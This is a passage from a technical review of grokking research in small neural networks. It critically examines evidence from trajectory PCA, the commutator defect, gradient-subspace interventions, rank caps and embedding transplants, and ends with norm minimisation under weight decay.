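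Xu compared the networks' training paths with random walks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes these as simulated paths with the same step lengths as the real ones but random directions. The first component's share of the variance was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher in the real paths than in the simulated ones. This rules out a pure random walk, but not a random walk with drift from weight decay. The difference may also be small in absolute terms, because this share varies little between random walks in so many dimensions. For 30 equal steps in 16,384 dimensions, its standard deviation is only about 0.3 percentage points, so 20 standard deviations would be about 6 percentage points.

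Runs without weight decay allow a more direct comparison, since almost none of them generalised. The table gives the share of variance in the first component for three groups of tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how deeply brackets are nested.

| Tasks | With weight decay (grokked) | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
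| One arithmetic task | 68–83% | "moderately high" |
| Three arithmetic tasks at once | 50–55% | 70–80% |
| SCAN and Dyck | 70–90% | 15–30% |

In Xu's networks with three tasks, the runs that grokked had less concentrated paths than those that didn't, and their first component explained a smaller share of the variance than a random walk's. On SCAN and Dyck, the runs that grokked had the more concentrated paths. The first component's share rises through grokking on SCAN, but falls on Dyck and in the networks with several tasks.

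The very low values on SCAN and Dyck may mean that the networks without weight decay had settled. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a random walk pulled towards one point eventually wanders at a fixed distance from it, with its variance spread over many components. A network that has fitted its data and only jitters would look like this, while one under weight decay would still be moving. If so, the first component's share of the variance would indicate whether a network is still moving in a consistent direction, which can happen with or without grokking.

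*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) had earlier reported a more striking contrast. The training paths of attention-only transformers collapsed onto three or four dimensions out of 16,384, counting the components that hold 90% of the variance. The same baseline reduces this contrast, because a random walk needs only six components. Transformers with MLP layers showed no clear collapse.

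### Rebuilding the network from its path

The share of variance does not show which directions the solution uses. To find out, Xu added the first *k* components of the total movement back to the starting weights and tested the resulting network. This analysis covered all the weights together and did not subtract the column means. The table gives results for one network that learned three tasks at a weight decay of 1.

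| Components | Share of movement | Addition | Multiplication | $a^2+b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Xu writes that the first component carries no ability to generalise. The table does not quite support this, because guessing would give an accuracy of only about 1%. It does show that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. The second component adds 4% of the movement and lowers accuracy on every task, while the third adds 2% and raises accuracy to between 74% and 95%.

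Across all settings with weight decay, networks trained on three tasks needed three to eight components to exceed 90% accuracy on every task, and those trained on two needed five to ten. This is better evidence of a low-dimensional solution than the variance share, because it tests what the network can do. The 91.7% share is less remarkable because the first component of a random walk holds $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance when the means are not subtracted.

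### How the commutator defect works

To compute the commutator defect, start from weights $\theta_0$ and take a gradient step on batch *A* and then one on batch *B*, which gives $\theta_{AB}$. Return to $\theta_0$ and take the steps in the opposite order, which gives $\theta_{BA}$. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at $\theta_0$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the defect is

$$D = \frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}$$

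A network with two weights, *x* and *y*, illustrates this. The losses on the two batches are $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac12(x+y)^2$, and training starts from (1, 1) with $\eta = 0.1$.

- *A* then *B*: the weights move to (0.9, 1) and then to (0.71, 0.81).
- *B* then *A*: they move to (0.8, 0.8) and then to (0.72, 0.8).

The end points differ by (−0.01, 0.01), a distance of 0.014. The two steps from the starting point have lengths 0.1 and 0.283, whose product is 0.0283, so the defect is 0.014/0.0283 = 0.5.

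For small steps, the difference between the end points is approximately

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe the curvature of each batch's loss. If the loss has no curvature, the defect is zero. But a rise in the defect does not have to come from a rise in curvature. If both gradients halve while the Hessians stay the same, the difference halves and the denominator falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. Gradients shrink once a network has fitted its training data. With cross-entropy loss the curvature tends to shrink too, so the net effect is hard to predict, and a study should report the gradient norms beside the defect.

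At each measurement, Xu took the median defect over nine pairs of batches, using plain gradient steps rather than the AdamW steps that trained the network. The defect counts as having risen when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked, it rose 600 to 1,600 steps before the onset (90% test accuracy), with an average lead of 1,117 steps. The defect eventually grew at least 513-fold in these runs, compared with at most 47-fold on the two tasks that never generalised.

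The rise in the defect cannot identify runs that will grok, because the defect also passes the tenfold mark on the non-grokking tasks, and Xu notes that the curves of the two groups overlap early in training. In the closest control, networks trained on the four grokking tasks without weight decay did not generalise, yet their defect accelerated comparably. A large defect may therefore depend on which task the network learns, regardless of whether it groks.

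### Whether the defect's timing follows grokking

*Early-Warning Signals* describes three SCAN runs at the same learning rate in which networks grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. The defect rose at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500. Grokking time varied almost ninefold, but the timing of the defect's rise varied only 1.5-fold. If the rise were a stage of grokking, it should come late in runs that grok late. In these runs, it looks more like a marker of early training than the start of a fixed delay before grokking.

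Xu reports that, across learning rates, the lead (the grokking time minus the time of the defect's rise) grows as a power of the grokking time, with an exponent of 1.27 in modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck. Exponents above 1 mean that the lead is proportionally longer in slow runs, but subtracting a constant rise time can produce this pattern. Suppose the defect always rises at step 1,000. A network that groks at step 2,000 has a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that groks at step 100,000 has a lead of 99,000. The lead is 99 times as long for a grokking time 50 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.17. The measured exponents are therefore compatible with a defect whose timing barely depends on when the network groks.

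The evidence from networks trained on several tasks is also less extensive than the number of conditions suggests. Xu reports that the defect rose before grokking in all 27 conditions with three tasks, and gives a chance probability of $2^{-27}$. But the 27 conditions come from only nine networks, each with one defect curve that Xu compared with three grokking times. Counting each network once gives a probability of $2^{-9}$, or 0.2%. With two tasks, the defect's lead over grokking was 53% of the grokking time at a weight decay of 1, 5% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.1, so it varies widely even within one architecture.

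### Whether the curvature lies outside the path

To locate the curvature, Xu split the commutator vector $\delta = \theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$ into a part inside the trajectory subspace and a part $\delta_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The ratio $\|\delta_\perp\|/\|\delta\|$ was about 1.000 in all 36 runs, which covered six tasks, three seeds and training with and without weight decay. Xu's "universal" finding that the curvature lies outside this subspace is based on this result.

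The number of dimensions alone predicts this result. A subspace of *K* out of *P* dimensions contains a fraction of about $\sqrt{K/P}$ of a random vector's length. For 24 of 290,000 dimensions, this is 0.9%, so the part outside has a relative length of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{24}{290{,}000}} = 0.99996$$

Any vector unrelated to the path would give a value of 1.000 to three decimals, in networks that grok and in those that don't.

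Xu recognised this problem and compared the trajectory subspace with random subspaces of the same size. The trajectory subspace contained 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the commutator's length as the random ones did. A ratio above 1 means that the commutator overlaps with the path more than chance predicts, so this result is evidence against the two being orthogonal, although Xu takes it as confirmation that they are. Even at a ratio of 2.9, the part of the commutator outside the trajectory subspace would have a relative length of 0.9997, which still rounds to 1.000.

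A similar problem affects the claim that the path "actively avoids" directions of high curvature. The evidence is that the cosine between training steps and commutator vectors was at chance level, but avoidance would require a value below chance. When Xu varied the learning rate, the alignment was 0.18 to 0.86 times the chance level at a rate of 0.0001, and 1.4 to 1.8 times at 0.01.

The ratio of 1.8 to 2.9 may itself be too high, because the trajectory subspace lies entirely in the attention matrices, which have 131,072 weights. The control subspaces come from the whole network. Let *q* be the share of the commutator's squared length that lies in the attention weights. Random directions within those weights then contain

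$$\sqrt{q\cdot\frac{290{,}000}{131{,}072}}$$

times as much of the commutator as random directions from the whole network. If *q* is 45%, in proportion to the number of weights, the factor is 1. If the commutator lies wholly in the attention weights, the factor is 1.49. The overlap could then be as low as 1.2 to 2.0 times chance. This correction is a calculation from the parameter counts, not a published measurement. Drawing the same number of random directions from each attention matrix would settle the question.

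Some excess overlap is likely anyway, because the commutator and the path both come from gradients of the same loss. In Xu's attention-only transformers, the ratio was 9.7 early in training and 2.1 late. To show that the overlap is specific to curvature, a study would need to compare it with the overlap of ordinary gradients.

A second basis, built from the leading right singular vectors of the current weight matrices, gave an apparently opposite result. Xu found that nearly all of the commutator lay inside it, 50 to 200 times the chance level of 0.005. That chance level assumes a subspace of about seven dimensions. But a right singular vector of a 128 × 128 matrix has only 128 entries and can apply to each of the 128 rows separately, so it spans 128 directions in weight space unless the analysis pairs it with a left singular vector. Without that pairing, the chance level would be at least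 ten times higher. Xu also reports that the overlap with the leading singular vectors of the weights falls below chance after grokking, which is incompatible with a ratio of at least 50 throughout training.

### Weakening the gradient outside the subspace

Measurements of overlap cannot show whether a network needs particular directions, so Xu also intervened. After step 500, when the networks had memorised their data, each gradient *g* became

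$$g_\parallel + (1-s)\,g_\perp$$

Here $g_\parallel$ is the part of the gradient inside a 16-dimensional trajectory subspace from an earlier run, $g_\perp$ is the rest, and *s* sets how much of $g_\perp$ is removed. At *s* = 0.75, grokking was delayed by 600 to 800 steps, or 20–25%. At *s* = 1, none of the 12 networks grokked. With a random subspace instead, intermediate values of *s* delayed grokking by less than 50 steps, but *s* = 1 still prevented it.

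Xu's intervention weakens the gradient outside the subspace of learned directions and leaves the part inside it intact. Xu concludes from the resulting delay that grokking requires motion along the learned directions. If anything, the delay suggests that the network needs the directions outside the subspace, as Xu argues elsewhere in the same study.

The contrast with the random subspace is also weaker than it appears. A random set of 16 directions contains about 0.7% of the gradient's length, so the formula multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 1 − *s*. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so it cancels this constant factor once its running averages adjust, which takes some tens of steps here. The random control is therefore close to no intervention, and we should expect almost no delay whether or not the learned directions are special.

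With the learned subspace, the factor does not cancel, so at *s* = 0.75 the learned directions have four times as much weight relative to the rest as before. The experiment shows that distorting the gradient towards these 16 directions slows grokking moderately, but not that another distortion of the same size would have less effect. Testing this would require a control subspace that contains the same share of the gradient as the learned one.

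Full removal does not confine the network to 16 dimensions either. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a steady gradient of (4, 1) changes both weights by about the same amount, and the step no longer points along the gradient. Weight decay also shrinks every weight. A cleaner test would project the optimiser's full update, including weight decay. The random control would then act like a lower learning rate. Grokking time was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate in Xu's sweep, so removing 75% of the update should make grokking take about four times as long.

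In the networks with several tasks, much smaller interventions seemed to affect grokking. When Xu removed 1% of the gradient outside the subspace, grokking took 29% longer with two tasks and 27% longer with three. Removing 10% or 25% prevented grokking within the training budget. But when Xu removed 50% with two tasks, the network did grok, at about step 36,900. Xu attributes this to an alternative route to the solution.

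Each of these results comes from a single seed, and repeated runs vary too much to establish such small effects. With three tasks, the same seed and no intervention, addition grokked at step 30,500 in one set of runs and at step 25,600 in another. That 4,900-step difference makes it hard to attribute the average 6,000-step delay seen with 1% removal to the intervention.

The effects also differ between tasks. Raising the defect made no difference in modular arithmetic, but in *Early-Warning Signals* a single push along the commutator direction moved grokking on Dyck from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same type of push prevented grokking. Three unmodified Dyck networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the acceleration needs replication across seeds. The experiment also lacked a control push of equal size in a random direction to test whether the commutator direction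 matters.

### Layers, heads and the query–key commutator

Xu uses a different commutator to compare layers and heads. It does not involve the order of training steps. It measures how far the query and key matrices of one layer are from commuting:

$$C = \|W_Q W_K - W_K W_Q\|$$

In Xu's networks with two or three tasks, *C* peaked at 20.5 to 27.3 in the bottom layer and 11.3 to 14.3 in the top layer. Within each run, the bottom layer's peak was 1.6 to 2.4 times the top layer's, compared with about 1.1 times in networks with one task. Which layer peaked first varied between seeds, so the data do not support a fixed order from bottom to top. Since *C* also grows with the size of the weights, dividing it by the norms of the two matrices would show whether the layers differ in anything besides weight size.

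The result for heads seems to support a shared process more directly. In a Dyck network with four heads, *C* was about 1.0 for every head at the start, 0.32 to 0.35 at step 600, and below 0.03 by the end. Without weight decay, *C* stayed above 0.94. *Early-Warning Signals* concludes that the mechanism operates across the whole layer rather than in particular heads.

Weight decay predicts nearly the same numbers without any learning. At a decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, each matrix keeps a fraction $0.999^{600}$ of its starting weights at step 600. Because *C* contains the product of two matrices, it falls to

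$$0.999^{2\times600} = 0.30$$

of its starting value. The four heads change together because the same decay acts on all of them. This is a shared cause, but one that also acts in networks that never grok. The relevant control is a network that trains with the same weight decay and does not generalise, and the comparison here used networks without decay.

Decay cannot explain why *C* first rises to a peak in the networks with several tasks. But *C* has a more basic flaw, because rotating the queries and keys together can change it without changing what the head does. Take

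$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

These matrices commute, so *C* is 0. Rotating the outputs of both by 90° gives

$$W_Q'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is unchanged, but *C* is now 7.1. *C* is one axis of the loop that Xu calls universal, so the loop's shape depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

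The order of events around this loop also varies by task. In modular arithmetic, one singular value of the query matrix came to dominate before the network generalised. On SCAN and Dyck, this happened after the network generalised, and *Early-Warning Signals* attributes the dominance in those tasks to weight decay.

### Recent updates instead of the whole path

PCA of the whole path mixes early and late movement. A rolling window avoids this by analysing only the last few changes in the weights. Xu used windows of ten changes and tracked $\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2$, the gap between the second and third components. The gap fell before grokking in all 18 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 39 on average. It fell in only one of the 18 runs without weight decay. It also did not fall on the two arithmetic tasks that never grokked, even with weight decay, which makes this comparison better controlled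 than most of the others.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the gap depends on the square of the step length. If the updates became one-sixth as long and otherwise stayed the same, the gap would shrink 36-fold. A ratio of singular values would not change. The ratio at the main break in the spectrum averaged 1.4 early in the runs that grokked, 2.5 in those without weight decay and about 3.4 on the two tasks that never grokked. This suggests a real difference in the structure of the updates, although only two tasks help distinguish differences linked to grokking from those linked to weight decay.

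In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) later tested how far such a signature generalises. Xu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 71 and tracked the ratio between the second and third eigenvalues of recent updates. With hidden units that square their input, the ratio rose sharply in all 15 runs with weight decay and in none of the 15 without it. Networks with ReLU units also grokked, but the ratio did not rise in any of 15 runs.

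The same study checked a theoretical prediction that hidden units with similar activity push each other apart. Late in training, the predicted signs held for at least 95% of the most similar pairs for both types of unit. The mechanism was therefore present in both networks, but its signature in the weight updates appeared in only one. A missing signature rules out a shared mechanism only if, according to theory, the mechanism must produce that signature in that architecture.

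In the networks with squaring units, the ratio rose about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, too late to predict grokking. The detector also gave false alarms in all three control runs tested when it used windows of five or ten updates, but gave none with windows of 20 or 30.

### Large gradients and useful movement

Research on ordinary training shows that a signal concentrated in a few directions may not reveal where a network learns. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few directions where the loss has the highest curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data. This suggested that learning happens in those directions.

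Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, restricted each training step to the high-curvature directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed those directions instead, the loss fell as it does in normal training. Song and colleagues call the alignment between the gradient and the high-curvature directions spurious, and found similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

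A loss with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$, the learning rate 0.02 and the starting point (0.1, 1). At each step *x* jumps between 0.1 and −0.1, while *y* shrinks by 2%. The gradient starts at (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along *x*, but the loss falls only because *y* shrinks. Keeping only the *x* part of each step would stop the loss from falling, and removing that part would not slow the decrease in *y*. Consistent with this, *BSFA* (2025) found that rescaling updates in the high-curvature directions barely affected training speed, while rescaling the others affected it strongly.

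Trajectory PCA is less prone to this error. In the example, the jumps in *x* cancel and the path's first component lies along *y*. But as the rebuilt networks showed, a component's size doesn't measure how much it contributes to the network's answers. Weight decay and random steps can produce large components that contribute little, and a small component can be essential.

The choice of subspace matters as much as its size. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) classified directions by how training changes a small difference in the starting weights. Training worked within about 300 directions in which such differences shrink, but it needed about 4,000 directions when it was limited to those in which the differences stay almost the same. Researchers who claim that a network learns in a low-dimensional subspace therefore have to specify how they chose the subspace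 and what the network can do within it.

Subspace analysis can show that a few directions are enough to rebuild a solution, or that two sets of directions overlap more than those in a matched control. These results don't establish that the parts of a network share a mechanism, because independent random movement also gives every part the same concentrated path. A stronger test would remove the learned directions from the actual training steps of one matrix and check whether the other matrices, left unconstrained, still change at the usual point in training. The control would remove equally large steps in other directions from the same matrix.

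## Changing one part of the network at a time

A researcher can test whether one matrix drives changes in the others by altering it during training and checking whether the others still change at the usual time. Every such intervention has side effects, so a control should reproduce them without the change being tested.

| Intervention on one matrix | Side effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze it | The network may become unable to solve the task | Freeze it at values from a network that has grokked |
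| Transplant it from a trained network | Its norm changes too | Rescale it to the norm of the matrix it replaces |
| Cap its rank | The cap requires a factorised matrix, which trains differently | Factorise the matrix without limiting its rank |
| Change its learning rate | AdamW's decay per step, $\eta\lambda$, changes with it | Adjust $\lambda$ so that $\eta\lambda$ stays the same |
| Change its weight decay | Neighbouring layers can rescale to compensate | Hold the ratio of the layers' norms fixed |

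Weight decay is especially hard to change in one place, because a two-layer ReLU network can shift size from one layer to the other without changing its outputs. Let the layers have norms *a* and *b*, and suppose that fitting the data requires a fixed product *ab* = *m*. If the training loss includes the penalty $\lambda_1 a^2+\lambda_2 b^2$, the smallest value that rescaling can reach is

$$2\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}\;m$$

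Quadrupling $\lambda_1$ raises this minimum as much as doubling both coefficients. Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero removes the penalty, because the first layer can grow without being penalized while the second shrinks. Turning off decay in one layer can therefore remove the penalty on both.

### Capping the rank of one matrix

If a fall in rank drove grokking, giving a matrix low rank from the start should make the network grok sooner. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tests this in the one-layer transformer by writing a matrix as *W* = *AB*, where *A* has *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows, so the rank of *W* cannot exceed *r*. The control is *r* = 128, which factorises the matrix without restricting its rank. Each setting had five seeds and 25,000 training steps.

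| Matrix | Cap *r* | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None factorised | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100.0% |
| $W_{in}$ | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| $W_{in}$ | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| $W_{in}$ | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| $W_{in}$ | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| $W_{in}$ | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| $W_E$ | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100.0% |
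| $W_E$ | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| $W_E$ | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| $W_E$ | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| $W_E$ | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

Capping the MLP input matrix $W_{in}$ at 32 left the mean onset almost the same as in the control. The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of this matrix, so the cap leaves ample room. With so few seeds, the difference in means has a standard error of about 3,100 steps, so the experiment could have missed a moderate speed-up or delay. The apparent delays at 24 and 16 are also within the noise, but they may be underestimates because the means exclude runs that had not grokked by step 25,000.

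The caps on the embedding $W_E$ had a clearer effect. They stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, although the solution needs only about eight directions. If the caps made no difference, there would be a 0.5% chance that all five control runs were among the ten that grokked. Oddly, rank 24 grokked more often than rank 32, but with five seeds each, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

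Some of the networks that failed to grok might have grokked with more training. At rank 32, the four runs that did not grok must have ended at about 15% test accuracy. The transformers that grokked without a cap averaged 16% test accuracy 3,000 steps before grokking began. Training the capped networks for longer would show whether they eventually grok.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The effective ranks also support this conclusion. At every cap, the capped matrix ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12, much like its factorised control. This was true even when the embedding was capped at rank 16 and no network grokked, so a low-rank embedding is not enough to produce grokking.

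The experiment is weaker evidence that the embedding drives the other matrices. Attention and the MLP both depend on the embedding's output, so capping $W_E$ restricts more of the network than capping $W_{in}$ does. A test of whether the embedding drives the other matrices would also track the ranks of the uncapped matrices.

### Why the control has to be factorised

Factorisation changes training even when it leaves the rank unrestricted. In the MLP with squared-error loss, a full-rank factorisation of the first matrix brought the onset forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. The speed-up was seven- to eightfold across three tasks. In the transformer, factorising $W_{in}$ delayed the mean onset from 10,500 to 14,100.

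Mehendale and Chopra point to two known effects of factorisation that could explain this. One is that it changes the speed of learning in each direction. If *G* is the gradient for *W*, then under gradient flow the product *AB* moves as

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\left(AA^\top G + G\,B^\top B\right)$$

For a single weight *w* = *ab* with *a* = *b*, *w* changes at a speed of 2*w* times the gradient. A weight of 4 moves four times as fast as a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so directions that are already strong grow faster.

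The other effect comes from weight decay. Decay on *A* and *B* penalises the sum of the singular values of *W*, while decay on *W* itself penalises the sum of their squares. The singular values 5 and 0 have the same sum of squares as 3 and 4, which is 25, but the first pair sums to 5 and the second to 7. Factorisation therefore adds a preference for low rank. This preference is negligible at the MLP's decay of 0.01 and strong at the transformer's decay of 1, which fits the MLP's speed-up and the transformer's slowdown.

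With its first matrix capped at rank 32, the MLP grokked at step 4,133, taking two and a half times as many steps as the factorised control. The ordinary MLP took three times as many steps as the capped network, so using it as the control would wrongly suggest that the cap speeds up grokking.

Penalising the sum of singular values tests the effect of lowering rank without factorising the matrix. The penalty lowered the effective rank of the MLP's first matrix to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without it, and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Because this MLP's solution uses most of its directions, the delay is weaker evidence about compression in general than the results from the transformer's caps.

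### Evidence that the embedding is the slow part

AlquBoj and colleagues argue that embeddings cause the delay in generalization, because their MLPs without an embedding layer learned modular addition without a delay. But modular addition is simple when *a* and *b* are treated as ordinary numbers, since the answer is *a* + *b*, or *a* + *b* − *p* if the sum is at least *p*. Modular multiplication has no such shortcut, and these MLPs failed to learn it. The comparison therefore shows that a helpful input can remove the delay, but not that the embedding's extra matrix causes it.

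They propose two reasons why embeddings learn slowly. In small batches, some numbers are absent, so their vectors receive no new gradient while weight decay continues. If a number appears in a batch with probability $p_i$, the average change in its vector $e_i$ under plain gradient descent is

$$-\eta\lambda e_i - \eta p_i\nabla_{e_i}L$$

We can check this explanation with a short calculation. With 97 numbers and 64 random pairs per batch, a given number is missing from 27% of batches, compared with about one in 40,000 when each batch has 512 pairs. Spreading the numbers evenly over the training set helped at small batch sizes but made little difference beyond 512, which is consistent with the explanation. However, grokking does not require numbers to be missing from batches, because the transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked while using the whole training set at every step.

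The other proposed reason is that the embedding *E* and the first layer *W* are coupled, since each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix. To counter this, AlquBoj and colleagues raised the embedding's learning rate tenfold, which accelerated grokking on all four datasets. These runs used batches of 512, so numbers missing from a batch are an unlikely explanation. But the change also strengthened the weight decay applied at each step, and showing that the embedding is special would require testing the same increase on another matrix.

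In their MLPs, the rank of *W* fell early, levelled off, and then fell again as the network grokked. The embedding's rank stayed largely stable, even though they consider the embedding central to the delay. This is possible because the network uses only the product *WE*, whose rank did fall. Training can rearrange the embedding's vectors without lowering its rank, and the embedding can keep directions that *W* discards. The size of a part's fall in rank is therefore not a measure of its importance for grokking.

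### Transplanting an embedding

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, supply the embedding instead of speeding it up. Their method, GrokTransfer, has two steps:

1. Train a small network until it generalises at least partly, and copy its embedding *A*.
2. Give a larger network the embedding *AB*, where *B* starts random, and train both factors along with everything else.

On addition modulo 113, the small network had only four embedding dimensions and 16 hidden units. Larger MLPs that received its embedding generalised with almost no delay. The method also worked when an eight-layer transformer received its embedding from an MLP. Training both networks took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for training the transformer from scratch. Some delay remains because the small network still has to grok, but it takes much less computation.

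An ablation indicates that the speed-up depends on the content of the transplanted embedding, not just on its factorised form. Xu and colleagues took embeddings from eight points in the small network's training and put them all in the same factorised form. The target network generalised well and promptly only when the donor had already grokked.

A four-dimensional donor limits the new embedding to rank four, yet the larger network generalises. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, random embeddings capped at rank 16 never led to grokking within the budget. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that a capped embedding fails because it starts in the wrong directions and has too few others available, not because low rank makes the task impossible.

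Experiments with fixed encodings support the same conclusion. An MLP that received each number as a separate symbol grokked, as did one that received general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI. When the numbers were encoded as sines and cosines at preset frequencies, the MLP memorised and generalised at the same time. Binary digits also removed the sharp transition for addition, but not for multiplication, so whether an encoding helps depends on the task.

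Xu and colleagues also proved that a transplant can remove the delay in a simpler problem. In their experiment, each input has 80,000 coordinates and the label is the product of the first two. A wide network trained from scratch on 400 examples memorised them by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80. A network with three hidden units cannot exceed 75% accuracy on this task, but it learns which coordinates determine the label. A wide network given the small network's first layer generalises almost perfectly after one gradient step.

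These results show that a good embedding is sufficient to remove the delay in these settings, but not that only the embedding can do so. AlquBoj and colleagues mention preliminary trials in which transplanting other MLP layers may have helped similarly.

### Transplanting the other parts

Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, transplanted every combination of the embedding, the unembedding and the blocks between them, which contain the attention and MLP weights. The donors were one-layer transformers that had learned *a* + *b* modulo 113, and the new networks had to learn 2*a* + *b*. Jia ran each setting with 12 seeds and rescaled every transplanted tensor to the norm of the one it replaced.

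| Transplanted parts | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to stable 90% accuracy | Average test accuracy, first 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 | 0.1% |
| Blocks | 0 of 12 | 30,000 | 0.2% |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 | 51% |
| Unembedding | 12 of 12 | 2,596 | 74% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 12 of 12 | 1,675 | 94% |
| Embedding and blocks | 12 of 12 | 1,354 | 96% |
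| Unembedding and blocks | 12 of 12 | 1,158 | 98% |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 | 99% |

Stable here means at least 90% validation accuracy over 21 checks, 50 steps apart, and runs that never reached this count as 30,000 steps. Changing the unembedding alone reduced the delay more than changing the embedding alone. Changing the blocks alone did not help, but including them helped in every combination. In these networks, the embedding is therefore neither the only part that can remove the delay nor the most effective one.

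The choice of tasks may favour the unembedding over the embedding. A Fourier solution for 2*a* + *b* at frequency *k* needs a wave in *a* at frequency 2*k*, but its waves in the answer still have frequency *k*. The new network can therefore reuse the donor's unembedding as it is, but either the embedding must gain frequencies or later layers must double the old ones. Transplanting between two networks that learn the same task would remove this asymmetry.

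Controlling for norm made a larger difference than most of those in the table. When Jia transplanted the embedding without rescaling it, the mean time rose from 4,221 to 18,033 steps. Without this control, a researcher could easily have concluded that donor embeddings hardly help.

In two-layer transformers, the donor's embedding became necessary for most networks. Only 2 of the 12 networks that received just the blocks and unembedding reached 95% validation accuracy within 10,000 steps. All 12 reached it when they received the embedding and unembedding, after about 1,283 steps, and adding the blocks cut this to 158 steps. On a version of the task with images of handwritten digits, networks that received the donor's later parts without its image encoder learned more slowly than networks that received no donor parts.

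How much a transplant helps also depends on the capacity of the rest of the network. Jia trained two-layer transformers to compute $aba^{-1}$ in the group $S_5$, comparing attention heads and MLPs of different sizes.

| Attention heads | MLP units | No transplant | All parts transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of size 32 | 512 | 43% | 80% |
| 2 of size 64 | 512 | 99% | 66% |
| 2 of size 64 | 1,536 | 94% | 95% |

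Transplanting everything raised accuracy in the network with four small heads but lowered it in the network with two larger heads, although both had the same number of weights. With a wider MLP, the transplant no longer lowered accuracy in the two-head network. In the four-head network, widening the MLP to 1,536 units also raised accuracy to 88% without a transplant, so larger heads and a wider MLP partly substitute for each other. No single ranking of the parts by importance holds across these networks.

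Freezing parts of a network after it generalises tests which parts keep the solution in place. When Jia continued training at the full learning rate, accuracy often collapsed temporarily. In one-layer networks, freezing the embedding and unembedding reduced the largest drop from 22 percentage points to 0.6. In two-layer networks, the same freezing still left a drop of 65 points, which fell to 1 point only when the first block was also frozen. Restoring the blocks to their earlier values during such a collapse raised accuracy from 19% to 66%, whereas restoring the embedding and unembedding did not help. The part that limits how soon a network generalises may therefore differ from the part that later makes it unstable.

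### Norm minimisation as a common pressure

Instead of having one part as its driver, grokking could result from a pressure that acts on every part of the network. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat derives such a pressure from weight decay. The network minimises $L(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, where *L* is the squared error on the training data and *θ* stands for all the weights. The argument concerns training after memorisation.

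1. Gradient flow never increases the total. A network that starts with *L* = 0 must therefore keep *L* below $\lambda\|\theta(0)\|^2$. With weak enough decay, it stays as close as we like to the set of weights with zero loss.
2. Near that set, the loss is flat along the set and curved across it. Its gradient points almost straight back to the set and causes almost no movement along it.
3. Movement along the set therefore comes from weight decay.

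If $P_\theta$ keeps only the directions along which the loss stays at zero, the result is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx -2\lambda P_\theta\,\theta$$

The network takes the steepest path to a smaller norm that the training data allows.

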